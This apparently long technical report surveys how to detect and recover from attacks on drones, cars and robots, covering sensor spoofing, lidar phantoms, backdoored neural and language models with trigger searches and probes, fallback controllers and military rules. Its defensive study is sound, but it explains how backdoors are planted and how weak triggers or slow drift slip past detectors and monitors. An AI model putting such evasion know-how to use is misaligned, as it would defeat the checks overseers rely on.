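| Warning | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 16.1 seconds |
| Warning and procedure | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 7.5 seconds |

Ten of the eleven ordinary drivers without a warning kept going, although Lanigan had expected most drivers in every group to stop because the attack was so alarming. The warning roughly halved the average time drivers took to lift their foot off the accelerator, but most ordinary drivers stopped only in the group that also had the procedure. Ordinary drivers with the procedure covered an average of 224 metres during the attack, compared with 828 metres for those with no information.

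The experiment measured how people respond to an obvious attack, so it doesn't show that a warning would help them notice a subtle one. The drivers also received their instructions just before setting off, which would have made the instructions easy to remember.

Less evidence supports training for subtler attacks. Durieux and colleagues recommend teaching pilots about spoofing and how to navigate without satellites, but did not test any training. SERC proposes simulated missions to teach drone pilots to stay suitably suspicious even when no alert has sounded. A test of such training would need to include ordinary faults as well as attacks. Every driver in Lanigan's experiment faced an attack, so the experiment could not show how many drivers with the procedure would also have stopped for a faulty speedometer.

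## Systems whose perception or decisions are learned

Engineers can calculate a drone's thrust from its rotor speeds, but they have no equation for recognising a pedestrian in the pixels of a photograph. For that they use a neural network, a program whose millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on examples. A second network may then choose how the vehicle responds. Since nobody can calculate the right answer independently, a monitor can't subtract the network's answer from it to form a residual, as it would for a position or a water level.

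In the control loop, the command *u* should equal *K*(*y*). A second computer with a copy of the network can check this by calculating *K*(*y*) again. The check would expose a saboteur who had altered the first computer, but it wouldn't reveal that the network had misread a taped stop sign, because both copies would make the same mistake.

Tests on labelled pictures show how often a network is right on similar pictures, but they are a poor guide to how it will handle a scene unlike any of them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how performance can fall rapidly outside the training data, even after changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant. Its example is a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. Engineers who keep tuning it to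 the test site may make it worse in the tropics, including in conditions it was trained on. If it then misidentifies a truck there, its operator can't easily tell whether someone has tampered with it.

### False objects and hidden objects

An attacker outside the system can make a network detect an object that isn't there, miss one that is, or misclassify one. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences and assesses whether each attack's errors would last long enough to change the vehicle's motion. For many attacks that fool a single component, they would not last long enough.

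A sticker is a fixed picture, so the attack has to keep working as the car's distance and viewing angle change. The researchers treat an attack that works on fewer than 90 per cent of camera frames as unreliable. If frames were independent, an attack that worked on exactly 90 per cent of them would succeed on ten in a row only 35 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frames are alike, so the true figure would probably be higher. A monitor can look for the frames where the attack fails, because a real parked car doesn't vanish and reappear several times a second.

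However, detection of real objects flickers too, so cars use tracking software that fills such gaps. This software can also turn an intermittent phantom into a continuous one. Some attackers have adapted to monitors by projecting a false image in short bursts.

A phantom lidar obstacle directly in front of a car could make it brake, but phantoms closer than 5 metres are difficult to create on modern sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues think a moving phantom further away is more feasible. The car tracks the phantom and predicts that it will cross the car's path, so it brakes.

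Software can also check whether a lidar scan is physically possible. A solid vehicle blocks laser beams, so if an attacker injects points in the shape of a car but leaves the road visible through it, software can reject the phantom. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for testing lidar perception under attack, includes phantoms designed to pass this check. It takes scans of real vehicles from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo and inserts them 15 to 20 metres ahead of a car, up to 3 metres to either side. It then calculates which beams each phantom would block, using 2,651 horizontal directions and 64 beam heights. A check based only on shape and shadow would be unlikely to reject such a phantom. However, these attacks are simulated, and real laser equipment can inject only a limited number of points over a narrow angle.

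The phantoms in *ATLAS* stay at a constant distance and bearing from the victim car, which might still make them detectable. If the car brakes, the phantom appears to brake equally hard at the same instant. A car could test a suspicious object by briefly changing speed, much as an operator can turn a camera to check whether its video is a recording. An attacker who could move the phantom independently of the car would pass this test.

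Someone can shape an object so that the detection network doesn't recognise it, but the object still reflects laser light. Zhang and colleagues, who compared lidar scans from neighbouring cars, used a separate check to find such hidden objects. Their software removes points from the ground and from walls on a stored map, then looks for remaining points outside the boxes the network drew around objects. It treats those points as signs of an attack and keeps the car away from the area they cover. On a real road, spray or blowing leaves could also produce unexplained points, so the false alarm rate might be much higher than in the researchers' simulation.

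Comparing readings from different kinds of sensor makes an attack harder, because a false camera detection matters only if it outweighs the evidence from lidar, radar or a map. But researchers have built physical objects that both cameras and lidar fail to detect. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* that combining sensors cannot completely protect a machine against attacks on sensor hardware.

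Small drones have fewer sensors to compare. Many use a downward-facing camera to measure how they drift over the ground. At low altitude or indoors, projected light can create features that seem stationary and make the drone drift. Its motion sensors could help detect this, but only until their errors grow too large.

### Backdoors and clean records

A backdoor is a hidden response planted in a learned model, which acts normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a phrase, a sticker or an ordinary object. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, which the buyer may never see, or by altering a model before passing it on. In *BadVLA* (2025), robot-control models backdoored with one kind of trigger completed more than 95 per cent of tasks when the trigger was absent, and the attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time when the trigger was present.

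A clean test record is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one scene in a million. A buyer who tests a model on 10,000 scenes has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it. A backdoored model would have about a 99 per cent chance of passing every test, so a perfect record reduces the odds of a backdoor by only about 1 per cent. The same tests would almost certainly reveal an accidental fault that affected one scene in 1,000.

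Buyers need evidence from the model itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme to develop detectors for finished models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the programme in 2019. Teams competed on models they had not seen before, and their two main methods were analysing the weights and searching for the trigger.

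Weight analysis is fast because it checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. It works best on smaller models when the inspector has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to distinguish from normal variation.

### Searching for the trigger

Software can search for a trigger in an image classifier by starting with a random patch and repeatedly adjusting its pixels until the classifier gives pictures containing the patch a particular wrong label. If one small patch works on nearly every picture, the model may have a backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models grew larger, but it needs a lot of computing.

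Clean models can also have patches that work this way. If a model was trained mostly on images of cows on grass, grass in an image may make it more likely to detect a cow. The programme called such weaknesses "natural Trojans", and they often caused false positives. An attacker can exploit them too, so finding one is useful even though it doesn't prove sabotage.

People may not recognise the recovered trigger either. One team used an image generator to make recovered triggers clearer, then asked 100 people to identify each one from eight options. They recognised a clownfish sticker 92 per cent of the time and a smiley 82 per cent of the time, but a wood-grain texture only 5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

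Language models are much harder to search. A trigger of five tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 3 × 10²² possible forms. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduce the search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training data:

1. They give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. They repeat this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. Poisoned models often reproduce training examples that contain the trigger.
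2. Software finds strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string before ordinary requests and looks for three signs. When the string contains the trigger, the model processes the rest of the request largely independently of it, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs sharply from what the model would otherwise produce.

The software doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

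*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner with a false alarm rate of 20 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. In six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varied, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all cases. A backdoor that changed a vehicle's steering according to the scene would resemble these more than the fixed-output backdoors.

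Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's files and may miss some types of backdoor. Microsoft has not yet tried it on multimodal models, which process images or other data as well as text. These include robot-control models that combine camera images with written instructions.

Another search method finds clues without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. An inspector would know what subject to investigate but would not yet have proof of a backdoor.

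### Looking inside the network

A network processes an input in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Even if a backdoored model's output looks normal, these internal numbers may change when the trigger appears. The simplest way to detect this is a linear probe. Let *m*₁ be the average list of numbers for inputs that set off the backdoor, *m*₀ the average for other inputs, and *h* the list for a new input. The probe calculates

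score = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) · *h*

A high probe score suggests that the backdoor is active. Reese and colleagues tested such probes on backdoors in 40 language models and measured AUROC, the probability that a triggered input scores higher than a normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average AUROC was 0.935, which is slightly optimistic because it used the best layer for each backdoor.

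The timing of the harmful output made a large difference. The average AUROC was 0.998 when training had always placed the output immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when training had placed it anywhere later in the text. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of normal inputs, the detector would catch about 96 per cent of triggered inputs in the first case and about 22 per cent in the second.

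The researchers had to know the trigger to train these probes, and a buyer normally doesn't know it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes trained on general contrasts, without the trigger, have also exceeded 0.99 in controlled tests. But this result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor designed to evade a known probe.

A backdoor also does not necessarily have a separate part that an inspector could find and remove. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that planted triggers that made models switch language largely used the same components as ordinary French or German. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that distinguished triggered inputs almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the model's response, so switching them off would leave the backdoor working. Reese and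 colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

Some defences for robots look for a trigger during operation. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) describes a method that finds parts of a camera image with an abnormally strong influence on the model's later layers, masks the suspicious area and reconstructs the image without the trigger. The method substantially reduced the success of attacks on several robot platforms. *TrustVLA* (2026) presents a defence for robot-control models, designed for triggers that occupy a small area, such as a patch or an object. If the trigger is a colour filter over the whole image or is inseparable from an object the robot needs for its task, the defence does not guarantee recovery and aims only to fail safely.

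Attackers can also make a backdoor less reliable so that it is harder to detect. In the TrojAI programme, the best detectors from four teams had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, most detectors did only slightly worse on weak backdoors, so these aren't always much harder to find. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker, because a trigger that works 20 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

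### Comparing with a trusted model

If an inspector has a trusted model that does the same job, differences between the two may reveal a backdoor. One of the most successful TrojAI methods for inspectors with little data created its own comparison models by training several "students" to imitate the suspect model, then used statistical tests to look for differences between the students and the original. Students trained on ordinary inputs should learn the normal behaviour without learning the response to a trigger they have never seen.

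A vehicle could also run two models from different suppliers and compare their answers during operation, but models that have not been tampered with also disagree. If each misclassifies 2 per cent of images and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 4 per cent. At ten images a second, they will disagree every two or three seconds. Requiring the disagreement to last longer before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but a short attack might then go unnoticed.

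Both models may also have the same backdoor. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* points out that adding more reference models doesn't help if they all inherited the behaviour from a common base. If only some of them share it, a rule that flags the suspect only when every clean-looking reference disagrees with it could miss a real attack. Two suppliers who started from the same public model would therefore offer less protection than they appear to.

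### Unfamiliar inputs

A novelty monitor checks whether an input resembles the data on which a network learned. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance *d*, which compares the network's internal numbers with their usual values:

*d*² = (*h* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h* − *m*)

Here *m* lists the average of each internal number over familiar inputs, and *S* describes how the internal numbers normally vary together. With only one internal number, *d* is its distance from the average in standard deviations. If that number normally averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a value of 160 gives a distance of 6.

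Such a monitor needs no examples of attacks, and a trigger can be unusual enough to set it off. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), methods based on the Mahalanobis distance and several others scored above 0.94 AUROC on a simple language trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well, but they did worse when the trigger depended on the context of a request.

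Novelty and attack are different things, however, and any combination of them is possible.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | Ordinary traffic | First snowfall |
| Attack | Phantom copied from a real car's scan | Strange sticker on a sign |

A novelty monitor may raise an alarm in both cases in the right-hand column and miss the phantom. Since attacks are rare and new weather or terrain is common, most of its alarms would have innocent causes. They could still be valuable, because a network may make dangerous mistakes over fresh snow even without interference. But an operator shouldn't treat each alarm as evidence of an attack.

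### Limits for systems that adapt

Monitoring is even harder when a system keeps learning after deployment. An operator can check a fixed model by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the hash of the approved version. This exposes later tampering, but not a backdoor that was already there at approval. An adaptive system changes its own weights, so either learning or sabotage could explain a different hash.

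A monitor that relearns normal behaviour can adapt as the system changes, but an attacker can exploit this by changing the behaviour slowly. Suppose a patrol normally takes 40 minutes, and the monitor accepts a change of up to 5 per cent from the previous week. If an attacker lengthens the patrol by 4 per cent a week, the monitor raises no alarm, and after half a year the patrol takes almost three times as long. A fixed limit of 60 minutes would reveal the change in the eleventh week.

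Fixed limits like this are the main expectations that still apply when nobody can predict individual choices. They are most useful when the operator can check them without relying on the learned system.

Speed and area limits are the easiest to check. A drone that can't exceed 10 metres per second will be no more than 12 kilometres from its starting point after 20 minutes in still air, whatever its network decides. An area limit, like a route check, needs a position that the attacker can't falsify. Neither limit reveals an attacker who stays within it. If a drone may search anywhere in a square of 2 by 2 kilometres, a hijacker can fly it anywhere in that square without breaking the area limit.

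A limit on target type is weaker because the system usually relies on its learned perception to identify the target. If someone alters a fishing boat so that the network classifies it as a warship, an instruction to attack only warships does not protect it. The operator can add a check that doesn't depend on the network, such as rejecting any supposed ship whose position is on land. That would stop some errors but not the attack on the fishing boat.

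Limits on outcomes give the system the most freedom. An operator might require a delivery drone to leave each parcel within 10 metres of the address, without specifying its route. A receipt or an independent photograph can confirm the result, but only after the flight. For a weapon, an outcome limit has to take effect earlier, for example by allowing only one shot before a person must authorise another. This limits the harm from a false target or a backdoor, though the first shot may still hit the wrong person.

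## What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that a machine has departed from its expected behaviour, but not why. A gust, a worn bearing or a false signal can each make a drone lurch sideways. The right response depends on the cause, but the machine often has to respond before anyone has identified the cause.

### Finding the suspect part

Each sensor supplies particular quantities, so the quantities that go wrong point to the sensor at fault. False gyroscope readings disturb a drone's tilt and rotation, for example, while a false barometer disturbs its altitude. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, use this in a system called DeLorean. After an alarm, it takes the last four estimates of each quantity *x* and calculates two changes:

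*e*₁ = |*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t*−1)| and *e*₂ = |*x*(*t*−2) − *x*(*t*−3)|

If both changes in a quantity exceed the median change in clean flights by more than three standard deviations, DeLorean attributes the alarm to the sensor that supplies that quantity. A single jolt usually exceeds this limit only once, so DeLorean ignores it. On its own, this rule suits sudden attacks but not gradual ones, because a position that drifts by 10 centimetres a second never jumps by several metres.

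In simulation, DeLorean correctly identified the attacked sensors in 95 per cent of cases on average, compared with 56 to 62.5 per cent for three methods based on residuals. Each method was also tested on 20 simulated missions with no attack and a wind of 15 kilometres per hour. DeLorean wrongly identified a sensor as attacked in one mission, while the other methods did so in three or four. Software can check actuators by comparing the command sent with the movement that followed.

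An alarm doesn't distinguish an attack from a fault, since a broken gyroscope and one disturbed by sound may give equally erratic readings. The difference may not matter for the next few seconds, because a drone has to stop using the gyroscope either way. *MDRC* (2026), a recovery method for traffic signals, relies on a separate monitor to flag suspicious readings and works without identifying the kind of corruption that caused them.

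The cause of the alarm matters more afterwards. Dash and colleagues estimate that the equipment for attacking a drone's sensors has a range of 26 to 200 metres, so a drone might escape an attack by flying on, but this wouldn't help if its gyroscope were broken. Comparing drones can help identify the cause. If every drone loses its position over the same hill, a transmitter is the likely cause, but if one drone loses its position everywhere, its receiver is probably faulty.

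### Replacing false readings

Voting among duplicate sensors works when one of them breaks, but a sound that disturbs one gyroscope will probably disturb its duplicates too. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives each physical sensor a "software sensor", which calculates what the reading should be from a model of the vehicle. If the two readings differ by more than a set limit, the autopilot uses the calculated one.

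In the researchers' main example, false gyroscope readings made a quadcopter turn over and crash, much as in the sound attack on the IRIS+. With software sensors, the quadcopter stayed level. The researchers report recovering six vehicles, two of them real, from every attack they tried. But the model drifts unless physical sensors correct it, and sensors under attack can't do that, so the method works only for a limited time.

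After an alarm, DeLorean replaces only the sensor readings it has flagged as false and keeps using the others. It saves the vehicle's estimated state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. To produce the replacements, it discards the current window, which the attack may have corrupted, and calculates forward from the previous one. The table shows how often three methods brought simulated vehicles to within 10 metres of their destination without crashing or stalling.

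| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors | Discarding all sensors | DeLorean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

Discarding every sensor is safer than relying on the software sensors, but the drone then flies less accurately. In one real flight it climbed to 18 metres instead of 10, and later landed 15 metres from its destination. With DeLorean, a drone on a similar flight stayed within 1.5 metres of its path during the first attack and landed at its destination. On four real vehicles, DeLorean succeeded in every test with up to three types of sensor under attack, and in 80 per cent of tests with all five under attack.

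The researchers made each window long enough for their detector to notice a steady false position within it. A gradual attack can last longer than one window and corrupt the saved states too. In one test, such an attack moved the drone 3.28 metres before the alarm, too little to spoil the recovery. A drift that went unnoticed for ten minutes could do far more damage, because every saved state would contain it.

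A swarm can sometimes correct such a drift. In simulations by Park and Yoo, drones with an independent position reference recovered their positions to within about 0.45 metres. Their neighbours, which had only radio-measured distances to those drones, recovered theirs to within about 0.56 metres.

### Recovering without breaking other rules

A drone that survives an attack can still fly into a building while recovering. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes a test in which an earlier recovery method stopped a drone from crashing but left it at 15 metres, below the 25-metre minimum for its mission.

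SpecGuard is a second controller that takes over after an alarm and hands back control when the attack ends. It learned to fly by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for obeying twelve rules, such as staying inside a permitted area and 5 metres away from obstacles. Against obvious attacks on one type of sensor, 92.1 per cent of simulated missions ended within 5 metres of the destination, and against stealthy ones 90.4 per cent did. With five earlier methods, the success rate against obvious attacks was 37.5 to 46 per cent. SpecGuard had no collisions even when recovery failed, but it failed to prevent 13.5 per cent of the rule violations that the obvious attacks were meant to cause. This rose to 24 per cent when the satellite receiver and gyroscopes were attacked together.

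DeLorean, one of the five earlier methods, succeeded about 46 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 94 per cent in its own simulations. The new tests took place in ten environments, including cities, and allowed only half as much final error. DeLorean's original tests had no obstacles, whereas collisions accounted for 81 per cent of its failures in the new ones. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the course.

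On real vehicles, SpecGuard recovered a drone in 18 of 20 missions and a rover in all 20. As in the DeLorean tests, the researchers inserted the false readings in software, so nobody has yet shown these success rates against real transmitters.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but complicated controller, such as a neural network, with a simple one that engineers have proved safe under stated conditions. A small monitor lets the complicated controller run only while the simple one could still bring the machine to safety.

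Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area, and the simple controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The drone needs 10² / (2 × 2), or 25 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone may cover another metre before the monitor reacts, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller at least 26 metres from the edge. It can do this without identifying whether a backdoor, a fault or bad training sent the drone there.

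False readings are a harder problem, because the monitor and both controllers may depend on them. If a spoofer can shift the reported position by 50 metres, the switch has to come 76 metres from the edge, and no fixed margin is enough if the shift can keep growing.

Proofs about the fallback also depend on the model's accuracy. *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (2020) guarantees recovery only while the difference between its simplified model and the real system stays below a set bound. An unrecorded parcel could push the difference above that bound.

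### Recovering from compromised software

Replacing sensor readings does not help if the attacker has taken over the program that uses them. An attacker can do this by sending a message longer than the memory reserved for it, so that the excess overwrites data that determines which instructions run next. Halting the program would stop the attack but could also crash a drone.

*Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) divides an autopilot into 12 to 26 parts and trains a small neural network to imitate each one. When a monitor detects that an attacker has hijacked a part, the matching network takes over. The network accepts only a fixed list of numbers, so an overlong message that hijacked the original part is unlikely to work on it.

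The tests covered five simulated missions, each attacked five times. With Chameleon, the vehicles ended an average of 7.8 metres from their destination, within the 10 metres allowed. When the hijacked part returned a fixed default value instead, the average was 48.2 metres. The default speed came from the start of the mission and included a climb, so the vehicle sometimes rose unexpectedly. These results are a good argument against crude defaults, but not against a carefully designed Simplex controller, which would respond to the vehicle's current state.

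Chameleon assumes that honest developers wrote the autopilot and that the attacker has no physical access. It therefore can't be relied on against an insider who altered the software before take-off.

### Holding, returning, landing or asking

Most drones also have simpler fallbacks, each of which needs something the attack may have taken away:

- **Holding position** gives people time to investigate, but a drone without a trustworthy position can't tell that it is drifting. In a wind of 5 metres per second it could drift up to 300 metres in a minute.
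- **Returning home** needs a position for the whole journey, so it is a poor response to satellite spoofing unless the drone can navigate another way.
- **Landing** needs only a reliable height and clear ground. Both DeLorean's and SpecGuard's developers warn that the ground may be unsuitable, or that the drone may fall into the attacker's hands.
- **Asking a human** suits slow attacks. In one SpecGuard test, an unprotected rover hit an obstacle five seconds after false gyroscope readings began, which leaves almost no time for a person to judge an alert.

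These fallbacks can follow one another. Software might steady the drone in the first second, move it away from people in the next ten, and then prompt an operator to decide whether to continue.

A drone that has lost satellite navigation may not need to abort. In October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had performed mission tasks and landed on a moving vessel at sea without GPS or a pilot, using its own cameras and motion sensors (Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026)). The announcement doesn't include the number of flights or the failure rate, and tests on fleet platforms have not begun.

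### Alarms that an enemy provokes

An attacker who wants to steer a drone tries to avoid setting off the alarm, but one who only wants the mission to fail may try to trigger it. If a drone lands whenever it detects spoofing, a crude false signal is enough to stop it, and improving the detector makes this easier. Similarly, the phantom vehicles that Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe do harm because a car brakes for them, as it should for real ones.

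Attackers who know a system's fallback can also use it as one stage of a larger attack. In the disputed Iranian account of capturing an American drone, the plan depended on the attackers knowing that the drone flew home by GPS when it lost its radio link.

The best defence is a response that gives an attacker little to gain from a false alarm. SpecGuard's tests deliberately triggered false alarms in simulated missions without attacks, and the second controller broke none of its rules. In a similar test, Chameleon's replacement networks completed all ten missions, ending an average of 5.4 metres from the destination. A false alarm that only switches the controller or the source of a reading does far less harm than one that ends the flight.

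An attacker could still trigger repeated alarms to keep a drone on a poorer backup. Choi and colleagues' system switches from software sensors back to the physical ones once the two agree again, so an attacker could stop the false signal, wait for the switch and start again. Requiring a longer period of agreement would reduce the switching, but the drone would then spend more time relying on the software sensors, whose model drifts.

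If the drone does have to abort, a secret key like the one for patrol routes could determine its landing site, so that the operator can predict where it will land but an ambusher can't. The attacker could also interfere again on the way there. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) rules out recovery paths that allow this, even if they would otherwise lead to safety. This might mean avoiding a short route home that passes the transmitter.

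### False and missed alarms in two kinds of drone

Suppose that responding to a false alarm costs *F*, ignoring a real attack costs *M*, and an alarm has a probability *p* of being real. Responding is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that flying a delivery drone back with its parcel costs €10 and losing the drone costs €5,000. Returning is then worthwhile if more than about 0.2 per cent of alarms are real. The earlier detector, whose alarms were real only 9 per cent of the time, is far above that threshold. But landing at once in a busy street could injure someone, which makes *F* much larger, so the same alarm might justify turning back but not landing.

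For an armed drone, a missed alarm could mean an attack on civilians or on its own side. A false alarm could let a target escape or leave soldiers without support they were counting on. If a commander considers hitting the wrong target ten times as bad as failing to hit the right one, holding fire is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

Here, *p* has to be the probability that interference has made the target wrong, which is lower than the probability of interference. An enemy who knows that any spoofing cancels a strike could protect a real target with a cheap transmitter. The operator can check the target with a camera or another source that the transmitter doesn't affect. The drone doesn't have to land to hold fire, and landing might give the enemy both the drone and its weapon. Armed forces have their own rules on when a weapon must break off an engagement.

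### Investigating afterwards

With a complete log, investigators can spend hours on a decision that the drone had to make in a second, using readings from before and after the alarm. They need each sensor's raw readings, not just the autopilot's combined estimate. The log should also contain the commands, the alarms, the software version and every change to the mission plan.

Storage and processing limit what a drone can record. Choi and colleagues note that logging takes up substantial resources, so autopilots usually log fewer variables than their control loops use, and log them less often. If a gyroscope takes 400 readings a second and the log records ten, the log keeps one reading in 40. That is enough to show a slow change of course but could miss the rapid vibration that would point to a sound attack. A drone could keep a few seconds of full-speed data in memory and save it permanently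 when an alarm sounds. DeLorean discards its current window of data after an alarm because the data is unsafe to use for recovery, but investigators would want it.

A saboteur who controls the drone's software may also falsify the log. To protect against this, the drone can calculate a cryptographic hash of each entry together with the previous hash, and send the result to the ground. If someone later changes an entry, it will no longer match the hashes on the ground. Sending one 32-byte hash a second takes only about 38 kilobytes over a 20-minute flight. The hashes don't show whether an entry was false when the drone wrote it, so investigators also need outside evidence such as radar tracks, weather records and logs from other drones nearby.

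If the evidence shows that a drone followed its software correctly to a false position, spoofing is more likely than a mechanical fault. If the drone flew accurately to a landing point that nobody had approved, investigators should find out who changed the plan. The log may show only which account made the change and when. A typing error and sabotage can leave the same entry, so telling them apart may depend on whether whoever made the change had a reason to open the plan.

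## Military requirements for predictability and tamper detection

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to break off an attack or get an operator's input before continuing if they can't complete it within the time and area their commander intended.

The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. A weapon that looks for any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous, because the operator has chosen a type of target but not a particular one. The directive excludes mines and unarmed drones, so it doesn't apply to a reconnaissance drone that has been spoofed into flying over the wrong country.

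### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. It does not use the word "predictable". What counts as anticipated depends mainly on what commanders and operators expect. They don't have to know which target a weapon will select, but its attacks must stay within the time, area and other limits they intended.

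Spoofing can defeat the area limit. If a weapon may attack only within 5 kilometres of a certain point, a spoofer who shifts the weapon's reported position by 8 kilometres could cause it to attack outside the permitted area while its own data shows it inside. The directive doesn't specify how a weapon should check its position.

The directive's definition of failure covers both faults and attacks, and its listed causes include software errors, human error, jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. Designers therefore have to reduce unintended attacks from all these causes, whether or not anyone can identify the cause in a given case. A failure can be "perceived" as well as actual, so an operator's mistaken belief that an enemy has compromised a healthy weapon arguably counts too. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while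 still carrying out the mission, which under the directive does not mean never firing.

A weapon can resist interference without detecting it. False satellite signals can't mislead a weapon that doesn't use satellite navigation, but such a weapon also can't warn its operator about them. Most of the directive's provisions concern resistance. The armed services must build in anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, and must make weapons that use AI resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

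The directive covers detection only in general terms. Weapons that use AI must follow the department's ethical principles, one of which requires the ability to detect unintended consequences and to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must also verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. Since spoofing changes the data inputs, it is reasonable to infer a duty to look for it, but the directive doesn't state one explicitly.

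Operators must also receive "transparent feedback on system status", through controls they can readily understand, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Status feedback helps reveal interference only if the attacker can't falsify it, and the acid pump's feedback was falsified.

Ashton Carter issued the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It described interference more narrowly, as "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which more clearly includes a spoofer who diverts a weapon without taking control of it. Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the 2023 version also added a requirement that relevant staff be able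 to inspect, audit and explain a weapon's technology and data sources. He connects this with the spread of deep learning, which is often hard to explain.

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Some categories are exempt, such as supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

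Some of these rules may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The memorandum also calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. These clauses treat a supplier with remote access as a possible saboteur. Someone still has to inspect or monitor the system to discover tampering, and the memorandum does require security and reliability tests.

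### UN and NATO texts

In 2019 the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under principle (f), states should consider physical security and other safeguards, including cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing, when developing or acquiring such weapons. The principle doesn't require a weapon or its operator to detect spoofing in use, and none of the eleven mentions predictability.

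NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI require reliability, with testing across a system's whole life, and governability, which includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't mention predictability by name either, and, as with the American directive, a duty to detect interference can only be inferred. Because they cover the alliance's use of AI in general, they don't specify whether a pilot, a commander or an engineer should be able to foresee what a particular weapon will do.

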